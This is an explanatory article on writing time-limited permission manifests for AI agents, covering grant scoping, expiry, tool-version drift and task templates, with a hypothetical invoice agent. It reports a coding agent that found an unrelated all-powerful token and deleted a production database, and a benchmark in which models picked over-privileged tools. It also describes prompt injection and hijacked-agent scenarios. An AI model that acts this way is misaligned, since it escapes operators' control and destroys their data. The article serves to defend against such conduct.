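# Permission manifests for AI agents: setting scope, ending access with the task, and reconstructing past permissions

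## What an AI agent's permissions are and why they need an end

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a file search, or a program that sends messages or makes payments. An agent's permissions are the operations it may perform on particular resources, such as reading one database table or writing to one folder. Organisations have given permissions to employees and ordinary programs for decades, and agents can log in with most of the same systems. The problem is that agents' tasks are short and varied, while the access organisations give them tends to be broad and to remain in place after the work is over.

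A permission manifest is an organisation's dated record of the systems, data sources and tools that an agent may use. Each entry is a grant, which allows one operation on one resource under stated conditions. A grant's expiry is its planned end, which can come at a set time, after a set number of uses, or upon an event such as the completion of the task.

### How an agent reaches a system

The model inside an agent can only produce output, so to open a database it has to output a request to use a tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how such requests are handled. A program around the model, called the runtime, sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to call it with. The runtime parses this, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages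 and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

So the model proposes an action and another component carries it out, which allows a check between the two. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) build their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, around this separation. They argue that a model's choice of a tool is never itself a decision to allow the action. The surrounding system still has to establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the request, enforce the decision and record it. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. It can sit in the runtime, in a gateway between the runtime and the organisation's systems, or in the target system.

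In a hypothetical case, a company's finance department uses an agent to reconcile the supplier invoices for March, checking that each invoice matches an entry in the accounts. The agent starts at 09:00 and has a two-hour limit, so its access ends by 11:00. A finance manager is its sponsor, the named person who answers for the agent and on whose authority it acts. The manifest holds three grants, which let the agent read one ledger table, read one folder of invoices and post to one finance channel in the company's messaging system. None of them lets it change the ledger, open another folder or pay anyone.

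Suppose the model generates a request to read the ledger table. The enforcement point checks the request against the agent's rules, which allow it. The runtime then presents a credential to the database, which returns the rows. A credential is whatever a system checks before it lets the agent in, such as a key or a (usually short-lived) token. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers.

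*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who admits visitors only if something they have matches something he knows. Two of the paper's design principles matter here. Access should be denied unless someone has granted it, and the guard should check every access to every object, not just the first.

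Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing. People often confuse the two. An agent with a valid token passes authentication each time, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, it may still not be authorised to make the request, because the person it works for never delegated that action.

Many teams also write restrictions into the agent's instructions, such as "do not touch production systems" or "never send data outside the company." These shape what the model tends to do, but they do not enforce the limits. The model reads them as text, alongside every email and document it processes, and a hostile sentence in one of those documents can override them. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary," writes Matt Silverlock of the internet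 infrastructure company Cloudflare in *The Agent Access Model* (August 2026).

In practice, an agent's access controls are often poorly separated from the code they are meant to restrict. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced control over files at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming content.

### Manifest, credential, enforced policy and log

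In everyday talk, people use "the agent's permissions" to mean four different things, and an investigator who confuses them will reach wrong conclusions. The table distinguishes them, using the invoice agent as an example.

| | What it is | For the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | What the organisation decided | Three grants that end by 11:00 | Whether any system applies the decision |
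| Credential | What opens the door | A token that the ledger database accepts | Whether the current task needs the access |
| Enforced policy | What the enforcement point checks | A rule that allows reads of one table and refuses writes | Whether anybody approved the rule |
| Log | What happened | An entry for each request, allowed or refused | What the agent could have done but never tried |

Nothing automatically keeps these four consistent, partly because credentials can't express every condition of a decision. Under OAuth, the standard by which one program obtains limited access to another on a user's behalf, a token carries scopes with names like "files.read". Surapani and colleagues list what such a scope leaves out: the purpose of the task, the set of relevant documents, the permitted recipients, a limit on the number of calls, and any rule that access stops when the task is complete.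 The finance manager's decision about March invoices includes nearly all of these, but an ordinary scope omits most of them. Unless the enforcement point restores the missing conditions, the agent can do more than anyone decided it should.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the connected systems to do at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. This includes any credential the agent can get at, whether or not anyone meant the agent to have it.

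An access token can allow far more than its creator intended, as an incident in April 2026 showed. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had set a coding agent to work on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Notebookcheck, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Its creator had intended it for managing custom web domains, but it could authorise any operation. The volume held the production database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, although the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the database.

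Railway's own account describes a system working as designed. Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface carried it out as it would have carried out a developer's command. In the table's terms, the credential was valid and the enforced policy allowed the deletion. The restriction to domain management existed only as somebody's intention, which no system could check. A manifest would have put that intention in writing, but it would not have stopped the deletion unless someone had also narrowed the token's scope or placed a check in front of it.

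### Why controls for employees and service accounts fit badly

Most organisations give employees access through roles, so everyone in accounts payable gets the access that accounts payable might need. They give programs access through service accounts, which are logins for software such as a payroll system or a nightly backup. Either method, though a natural choice for an agent, gives it standing access, meaning access that stays in place whether or not a current task needs it.

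Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that organisations settled for granting people access by role because working out access task by task was infeasible. An employee does dozens of things a day and records few of them in the access system, but an agent's task usually arrives as written text that another program can read before the work begins. By Noyan's argument, the reason for granting broad access has largely gone for agents, yet companies still tend to give an agent at deployment every credential its role might need. A compromised or misbehaving agent can use all of them, including those irrelevant to its task.

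A service account suits an agent no better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers typically create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files, attach standing permissions and never review them. An agent inherits these problems and adds two more. It chooses its actions while running, based on inputs its developer never saw, and it can delegate work to other agents. A payroll program with too much access will normally leave the excess unused because nothing in its code calls for it, but an agent might use it.

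Permissions can also last much longer than the task they were granted for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used a separate dataset on the same product and reported a median session of one minute, with 27 minutes at the 99th percentile and 94 at the 99.9th. These figures cover one coding product early in 2026, and a stop may mean only that the agent had a question, so they are a rough guide to the length of tasks elsewhere. Longer runs have probably become more common since. Silverlock notes that for human staff, least privilege is often a policy reviewed quarterly. If the invoice agent's token stayed valid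 until the next quarterly review, it would remain usable for about a thousand times as long as the two hours the task may take, a gap so wide that even a large error in the estimated task length would hardly matter.

According to Silverlock, credentials that are still valid after a task ends remain in memory, in logs and in the settings of the machines that used them, where someone else can pick them up. Another agent can also pick them up, as PocketOS found.

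Even careful administrators also have trouble setting an agent's permissions because one agent serves many tasks. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the service where developers store and share code, through a common type of token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the assistant more access than it needs for any one of them.

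Outside software development, an agent's permissions can cover a wider range of systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payments at once. Anyone who can steer that agent effectively has access to all four.

Excess permissions are normal even without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. The vendor has products to sell, and an unused permission may cover a rare emergency, so the 1% figure probably overstates the problem, but actual use would have to be far higher for the problem to disappear.

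### What happens when nobody looks again

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance that six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in May 2026. One of its scenarios describes a fictional procurement agent that handles approvals and supplier correspondence. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and the contract store, and it evaluates those permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.

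Nothing goes wrong at first, and over time other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions implicitly. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker can now modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted party uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The logs delay detection because they show a trusted agent using valid permissions.

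The agencies draw several lessons from the scenario, including some about over-privilege and weak identity controls. The timing deserves at least as much attention. The original decision to grant access may have been reasonable, but the organisation had no later point at which the access would lapse unless someone renewed it, or at which someone had to check whether the procurement agent still needed the contract store. Standing access continues even after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

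The same fault can occur on a smaller scale within a single run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks an agent's entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision long after the reasons for it have gone. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, and to update remembered results whenever the authority changes.

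They also gave the principle of least privilege its classic wording: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Because this wording refers to a job, it can be read as limiting how long privileges last, as well as how broad they are, which is the usual reading. Once the March invoices are reconciled, for example, that job no longer requires any privileges. On this reading, least privilege includes an expiry date, and a narrow permission that never ends still violates the principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity.

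*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes letting agents keep default standing permissions for routine tasks where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to reverse, and limiting access to sensitive interfaces and control systems to the task's duration. That seems sensible for an agent that looks up public holidays, but it is harder to apply to the invoice agent. That agent mostly reads, which changes nothing, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of a supplier's bank details. Even a permission that an organisation means to keep for a year benefits from an end date, because otherwise it lasts until someone remembers to remove it.

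Expiry also has a limit, because it does not restrict what an agent can do while its access is valid. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, far less than any time limit an organisation would set for a real task. If the token had expired when the domain work ended, the agent would have found a token that no longer worked. But if the agent had received the same all-powerful token that morning for legitimate work, a two-hour limit would not have prevented the deletion. The invoice agent's time limit protects the ledger only after 11:00. Between 09:00 and 11:00, the ledger is protected by how narrow the three grants are and by an enforcement point that actually applies them.

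## Writing the manifest: systems, data sources and tools

The invoice agent may read a ledger table, read a folder of invoices and post to a finance channel. That description is enough for a finance manager to approve, but an engineer needs more detail to configure the database, as does an auditor who asks in November what the agent could reach one morning in April. The two tables below record the same decision in enough detail for both of them. The company and everything in the tables are fictional.

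| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manifest ID and version | INV-RECON-2026-03, version 1 |
| Agent and model | invoice-agent, build 4.2, on the provider's model release of 10 February 2026 |
| System prompt and tool list | Copies on file, with hashes 9f2c… and 41be… |
| Task ID and purpose | FIN-3107: match each supplier invoice for March 2026 to an entry in the accounts and list the mismatches |
| Sponsor | Amara Okafor, finance manager |
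| Approver | Lena Brandt, owner of the ledger system |
| Grants | G1, G2 and G3 (next table); everything else refused |
| Prohibitions, which override grants | No change to the ledger or to supplier records; no payments; no bank details in messages |
| Right to delegate | None |
| Start | 2 April 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| End condition | The agent has posted the mismatch list and the workflow system has closed FIN-3107 |
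| Latest end | 2 April 2026, 11:00 UTC |
| Who may revoke | Okafor, Brandt, or the security officer on duty |
| Status history | 1 April 15:20 draft; 1 April 16:45 approved; 2 April 09:00 active |

| Grant | System | Data source and sensitivity | Tool and version | Operation | Argument limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Ledger database | Table supplier_entries; confidential | ledger_query 2.3.1 | Read | March 2026 entries; at most 500 rows a call |
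| G2 | Document store | Folder invoices/2026-03; confidential, includes bank details | file_read 1.8.0 | Read | Paths inside the folder |
| G3 | Messaging system | Channel finance-recon; 12 staff can read it | channel_post 3.0.2 | Post | Text field only; at most 5 messages |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, so a matching hash is good evidence that the file is the one somebody approved.

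### What goes wrong when a field is missing

The ID and version link each log entry to the permission decision in force at the time. Suppose Okafor extends G1 to February's entries at 09:40. If she issues this as version 2, an investigator can see that a request for February data at 09:30 broke the rules and that the same request at 09:50 did not. If she edits version 1 in place, the investigator can't tell which of the two requests was allowed.

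Approvers judge an agent partly by how a specific build, running a specific model, behaved in testing. If the manifest lists only "the latest model", the provider can replace the model that chooses the agent's actions while the permissions stay the same, and nobody can later tell which model was running.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, needs recording because it can change from task to task. Pirch and colleagues describe how the runtime assembles it anew for each incoming event from the agent's identity, its memory, the session so far and the descriptions of its tools. One build can therefore start two tasks with different instructions and different tools, and access systems don't record the difference. The ledger database stores the fact that an account may read a table, but not that the model's prompt on 2 April also described a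 payment tool. The prompt doesn't enforce permissions, but it may be the best available explanation of why an agent attempted something. The tool list shows which requests the runtime was ready to carry out. A hash taken at approval covers only the fixed parts of the prompt, so the runtime also has to save the assembled version when the task begins.

The end condition needs a task ID to identify the task whose closure ends the agent's access. The stated purpose helps a reviewer judge whether the agent misused that access. G2 lets the agent open any March invoice, whether it is matching payments or compiling a list of suppliers' bank accounts, and only the stated purpose makes the second activity a misuse.

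*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant that a team in a hurry launches on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed delegated authority and changes the agent made to suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Because the agent has no named sponsor, the auditors have nobody to ask whether it was meant to touch supplier records. When the data belong to someone other than the sponsor, the approver should also be someone other than the sponsor. Okafor, for example, wants the reconciliation done, but Brandt knows what else is in the ledger table.

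A manifest that named the system but not the data source would let the agent read the payroll tables if they sit in the same database. Leaving out the sensitivity would make risky combinations of grants harder to spot. G2 and G3 each look harmless, but together they let the agent copy a supplier's bank details from a confidential folder to a channel that a dozen people read. An approver might notice this if one grant is marked "includes bank details" and the other "12 staff can read it".

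A tool's name is not enough to identify it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name, and they recommend an allow list of tools and versions. Their guidance also gives a fictional example of an operation with no argument limits. An organisation gives an update agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Limiting write access to the directories that patches use would have blocked the deletion but allowed the patch.

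Explicit prohibitions are useful even in a manifest that refuses everything it does not grant. An agent with no payment grant already cannot pay anyone, but if somebody editing in a hurry adds an overly broad grant, a written prohibition still blocks payments. Prohibitions can also cover content, as the ban on bank details in messages does, although that rule is enforced only if an enforcement point inspects the text of each message.

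A manifest with prohibitions also has to state which rule applies when two conflict, because existing tools resolve conflicts differently. In OpenCode's *Permissions*, the documentation of a coding agent's settings, the last matching rule applies. In *agent-perms*, a proposed permissions file that several coding agents could share, deny rules take precedence over allow rules. If one rule forbids all writes to a shared drive and a later one allows writes to its reports folder, the agent could write a report there under OpenCode's order of precedence but not under that of *agent-perms*.

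The manifest should state whether the agent may delegate its access, because readers could take an omission as either permission or prohibition. The invoice agent might start a second agent and give it the ledger token, leaving the second agent with access that no manifest describes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to begin unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. If delegation is allowed, the entry should list which grants the agent may pass on, to whom and until when.

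Without a start time, Brandt's approval at 16:45 would have given the agent access to the ledger overnight, about 16 hours before anyone was watching. The end condition closes access when the task finishes early, and the latest end closes it if the task never finishes, as a later section explains. Times in the manifest need a time zone. On 2 April, 11:00 in London is 10:00 UTC, so if the zone is missing, a database that uses UTC could end the agent's access an hour later than a manager in London expects.

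The list of people who may revoke access matters when something looks wrong and Okafor is on a plane. If a duty officer first has to find out whether she is allowed to cut off a finance agent, the agent can keep acting in the meantime. The status history must record each change as a new line. A single status field would read "expired" by the afternoon, and nobody could tell from it when the grants had been active.

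### How specific a grant has to be

Suppose the company also runs a coding agent, and the agent's manifest lists "GitHub" among its systems. That entry would fit both the coding assistant's broad token, described earlier, and a token that could only read one project's bug reports.

If a manifest entry is just "GitHub", engineers have to guess what the approver meant. Suppose the entry instead allows the agent to read the code and issues in the repository example-co/invoice-matching, and nothing else. Two engineers working independently could then both refuse a request to close an issue in that repository and a request to read the payroll repository. A reasonable test of any grant is whether two people with only the manifest would give the same answers to a few plausible requests.

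Using the target system's own names for permissions helps, provided somebody checks what the names mean. In GitHub's permissions reference for agentic workflows, the id-token permission accepts only the values "write" and "none". Setting it to "write" lets a workflow request a short-lived token for logging in to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but doesn't let it change anything in a repository. An approver who takes the name literally may worry about the code and overlook the cloud accounts, so a grant should include both the official name and a plain description of its effect.

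Skills can also make a manifest vague. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with its own programs, that extends what an agent can do. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill generally describes how to reach a goal without fixing a sequence of actions, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Listing "invoice-matching skill" in a manifest doesn't specify what the agent may do, so the manifest has to list the tools as well.

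### Tools that change after approval

A manifest can become inaccurate without anyone editing it. Suppose an update to the messaging tool lets channel_post send files as well as text. The manifest still describes a tool that posts text. Argument limits are safer against such changes when they list what the agent may send rather than what it may not. G3 allows only the text field, so an enforcement point that checks arguments would refuse the new option. If the limit had said "no attachments" and the publisher had called the new field "media", the files might have gone through.

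Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for discovering and calling external tools. A publisher runs or distributes an MCP server, and the agent's software fetches descriptions of the server's tools. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the "rug pull", in which a server's tool descriptions, code or address change after users have come to trust it. It reports that MCP clients at the time did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

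MCP servers commonly change between versions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, 21,643 servers, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these silent changes may be minor, because the paper counts every rewritten description, whether it clarifies a sentence or describes a new function, and 36.4% of the servers had one. Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found no overt case. Most of the changes are presumably ordinary maintenance, but they can still make a manifest wrong.

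The census understates the problem in another respect, because the registry does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tracked the tools, found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the servers' initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

The usual first remedy is to pin the version, which means recording an exact release number and refusing to run any other. This stops a new release from arriving unannounced, but it also delays security fixes until somebody approves them. A pinned tool can still change its behaviour. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks, with versions pinned. Seven of the tools began to give different responses, though none showed signs of malice. Three were weather tools whose content had legitimately changed. Another, which recommends cloud documentation, reached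 the maximum on the study's scale of difference within 55 days. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled them, because they relied on an unpinned library, and a different release of it worded its error messages differently.

A pin also can't prevent changes to a remote service, because its operator can change what runs at the same address. The address can change too. Kraishan found 370 servers that had switched to a different host under the same registry name. Most were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan advises recording the host and a hash of each downloaded package, and asking for consent again when the host changes.

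The second remedy is to hash the tool definitions. At approval, a program computes a hash of each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and stores it in the manifest. The enforcement point repeats the computation when the task starts and whenever the agent's software reloads its tools. If the hashes differ, the tool stays off until somebody has looked at the change. This check catches the channel_post update, since a new argument alters the definition, but it misses code changes that leave the definition the same.

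For those cases, Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's outputs for a set of test inputs at approval and comparing its later outputs with them. They tried this on an agent that worked through 16 tasks with tampered tools. Wrong values reached 15 of the tasks without the check and 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The agent completed its tasks in every condition, so a sponsor who checked only for completion would have missed the wrong values. A full check needed up to 512 calls to a tool, each of which actually runs it. That is acceptable for ledger_query, which only reads data, but channel_post would need a test channel.

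The third remedy is to compare the manifests regularly with what is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically reconcile it with the live agents, and deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. For a permission manifest, the comparison should also cover the model release, the tool list and the hashes. It can reveal an agent with no manifest, a manifest whose agent is no longer running, or an unlisted tool.

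*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of an MCP registry, found that concentrating these checks on tools with a record of changing misses too many of the descriptions that need another look. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and checking every description regularly. Kraishan found that among servers that changed at all, the median first change came on the day of publication. A monthly check would suit an inventory of standing agents, but for a two-hour task the comparison has to happen at 09:00, when the grants become active.

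### What existing formats can express about time

Deployers who want to adopt an existing machine-readable format for describing permissions have several to consider. These formats differ in who writes them, and most offer little support for ending permissions when a task ends.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) is the closest fit. This proposed internet standard lets a program request much narrower permission than an ordinary OAuth scope, such as permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. The request is a structured list, and each item has a type defined by the operator of the target system. Items can use common fields for location, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and level of privilege. G1 would translate quite well into this format.

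The common fields do not include a time. The access token's expiry applies to the whole token, but a type may add its own time field. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example for tax records in which a duration_of_access field is set to 30 days. A server must refuse an item that contains fields its type does not define, so the finance department cannot write "until FIN-3107 closes" into its request unless the ledger's operator first adds support for it. The standard also defines no metadata for describing types, so the parties have to agree on their meaning separately. Zehavi (2026) points out this gap in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* and proposes a remedy.

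An item that lists several operations and several resources grants every combination of them. For example, an item that lists "read" and "write" beside "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, including writing to the contacts. Each grant in the invoice manifest therefore pairs one operation with one resource. There is also no standard way to decide whether one arbitrary request is broader than another, so checking that a token stays within its manifest requires rules written for each target system.

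*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and tested five commercial agents. Some of the proposals use a simpler scheme familiar from phones, in which the user answers a request for access with "Always", "Once" or "Never". In the invoice task, "Always" would leave the agent with access after the task ends, while "Once" could mean 200 prompts if the folder holds 200 invoices. Michael and Roesner note that people tend to grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar objection to mobile-style permissions, because an agent often needs several pieces of data to answer a single query. The commercial agents let users change their choices later, which the academic proposals largely neglect.

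The optional "allowed-tools" field in an agent skill lists tools that are approved in advance, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains. In at least one major agent, the field removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves every other tool callable. Copying it into a manifest as the limit of what a skill can do would therefore be a mistake. It would also mean relying on the skill author's judgement about how much access the skill needs, which is not always right. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%.

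A capability lease is a right that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. Project Navi (2026), a company that builds a platform for software-development agents, proposed a data model for such leases in a response to the US standards agency NIST. The design, which remains one company's proposal, runs the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers, and includes a step for a person to give informed consent.

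Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose agent-permissions.json, a file in which a website, rather than the agent's deployer, states what visiting agents may do on the site. They model it on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Some of the file's entries are rules about page elements. A site might forbid clicks on one button, or allow at most ten posts an hour, and the software that drives the agent's browser can enforce such rules exactly. The other entries are guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, which the model reads as part of its prompt. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile site could use these guidelines for prompt injection, and they advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input.

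The file is advisory. It applies to every visitor, whereas a deployer's manifest covers one agent and one task. An agent that respects both may do only what both allow. If the invoice agent had to look up a supplier on the supplier's website, Okafor's manifest would determine whether it could visit the site, and the site's file would state whether it could submit the search form.

The schema in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* has few time settings. It provides for a date of last update, a window for rate limits and a daily range of hours, such as 08:00 to 20:00 UTC. It has no field for an expiry date, a task or a revocation, and it rejects fields that it does not define, so a site that added an end date would publish an invalid file. The file also keeps no history, so an organisation that wants to show later what a site allowed on 2 April has to save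 its own copy that day.

The table shows the timing of the invoice task in each format. The task runs from 09:00 until it is done, and no later than 11:00 on 2 April.

| Format | Who writes it | What happens to the invoice task's timing |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Rich Authorization Requests | The requesting program, within types that the target system's operator defines | The token can expire at 11:00; "until the task is done" needs a custom field or an early withdrawal |
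| Mobile-style choices | The user | "Once" ends too early, "Always" does not end |
| allowed-tools in a skill | The skill's author | Lost, because the field is only a list of tools |
| Capability lease | Whoever issues the lease | The lease can end at 11:00; the issuer has to end it early if the task finishes first |
| agent-permissions.json | The website's owner | 09:00 to 11:00 would apply every day, to every visiting agent |
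| OpenCode's rules | The agent's user | Lost, because the three required fields are action, resource and effect |

No common standard for the deployer's own manifest appears to exist as of December 2026. Competing proposals include *agent-perms* for coding agents and JSON Agents' *Portable Agent Manifest (PAM) Specification* (2025), which describes an agent's capabilities, tools, runtime and governance in one file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the relevant standards immature.

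Until a standard format is stable, an organisation has to keep the manifest in its own format and translate each grant into whatever the target system accepts. The enforcement point must then apply any condition that the target system cannot express, such as G1's limit of 500 rows.

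## Deciding how much access a task needs

Before writing the invoice agent's three grants, someone had to work out that matching March's invoices requires the supplier_entries table but not, say, the supplier address book. Whoever makes this decision can over-grant, giving an agent access its task doesn't need, or under-grant, withholding access it does need.

Noyan argues that a security control should lean towards refusing risky permissions, because a compromised agent can use an excess permission, while a missing one only stops the task. Under-granting can still harm security indirectly, because each task that fails for lack of a permission gives policy owners more reason to over-grant. Silverlock observes that they may do this just to avoid support tickets.

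An organisation can set an agent's access in an approved template, predict it from the task's description, let the agent ask for more as it works, or start with broad access and remove what the agent doesn't use. All four methods put the decision outside the model.

### Why the model should not choose for itself

Instead of deciding in advance how much access a task needs, a developer might give an agent several tools and trust it to pick the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how 11 models behave when given this choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. All six tools can complete the task, but three give the agent more power than it needs. For instance, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and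 one that searches the whole workspace, including email and files.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The model has five turns to try again, switch tools or give up. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the behavior more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

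Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it seems to do little to teach them to choose tools with no more access than a harmless task needs. Training a Ministral model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a benchmark of harmful tasks from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The same training raised a Qwen model's rate of over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%.

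These rates don't carry over directly to real deployments, because every scenario in the study gives the agent a powerful tool it doesn't need and makes every ordinary tool fail once. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But the remedy doesn't depend on the exact rate, because an agent can't use a tool that the enforcement point blocks. If ledger_query times out, the invoice agent can't fall back on a database administrator's tool, since no grant covers one.

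### Approved task templates

A task template is an approved, reusable description of what one kind of task may access. In Silverlock's Agent Access Model, somebody writes the template once and each run fills in the details, such as the month. Twelve monthly reconciliations therefore need only one template, and the number of policies grows with the kinds of task rather than the number of runs.

The template alone doesn't determine the agent's access. When a task starts, a component outside the model intersects the template with the authority of the person who started the task and the authority of the agent's own service. It then applies the policies of the resource owner and the organisation. What remains is the task's ceiling, which contains only the operations that all of them allow:

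ceiling = template ∩ sponsor's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ owner's policy

For the invoice task, the calculation might look like this.

| Operation | Template, filled in for March | Okafor's authority | Agent service's authority | Owner's policy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ledger entries | March 2026; at most 1,000 rows a call | All months | All months | At most 500 rows a call | March 2026; at most 500 rows a call (G1) |
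| Read invoices | Folder invoices/2026-03 | All invoice folders | Whole document store | All invoice folders | Folder invoices/2026-03 (G2) |
| Post to finance-recon | Text or files; at most 5 messages | Text or files | Text or files | Text only for agents | Text only; at most 5 messages (G3) |
| Read the supplier address book | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for agents | Refused |
| Change ledger entries | No | Yes | No | Finance staff only | Refused |

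Where two limits differ, the stricter one applies, so G1's limit is 500 rows. Okafor can change ledger entries herself, but her agent can't, because the template doesn't include that operation. The template includes the supplier address book, but the owner's policy removes it.

The calculation has to include the sponsor's authority. Otherwise an intern who may not open supplier invoices could start the agent and have it read them for her. With her authority included, the ceiling excludes G2, and the system should refuse to start the task because the agent can't match invoices it can't read. The timing of the calculation also matters. If Okafor moved to another department overnight, a ceiling computed at 09:00 would reflect the move, but one computed at approval the previous afternoon would not.

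In Silverlock's model, nobody can raise the ceiling of a running task. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling, and policy can narrow its access during the task, as a later section describes, but broader access requires a newly authorised task, isolated from the old one. In the earlier example, Okafor extended G1 to February's entries at 09:40 by issuing version 2 of the manifest. Under Silverlock's model, she would start a second task instead. This is less convenient, but it prevents a hostile sentence in an invoice the agent opened at 09:15 from helping to widen that agent's access.

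A template can also limit the form of an agent's output. Silverlock describes a finance agent that reconciles payments every night and posts a summary with fixed fields for status and totals, and none for free text. G3 allows any text. Limiting it to a fixed form with an invoice number and an amount for each mismatch would leave much less room for a bank account number.

Microsoft sells something similar in Entra, its identity and access management system. An Entra access package bundles permissions, roles and access to resources into one approval, and Microsoft describes each resulting assignment as time-bound. A package works like a task template only if the administrator limits it to what a task needs, and they could just as easily build one that covers everything an agent might ever do.

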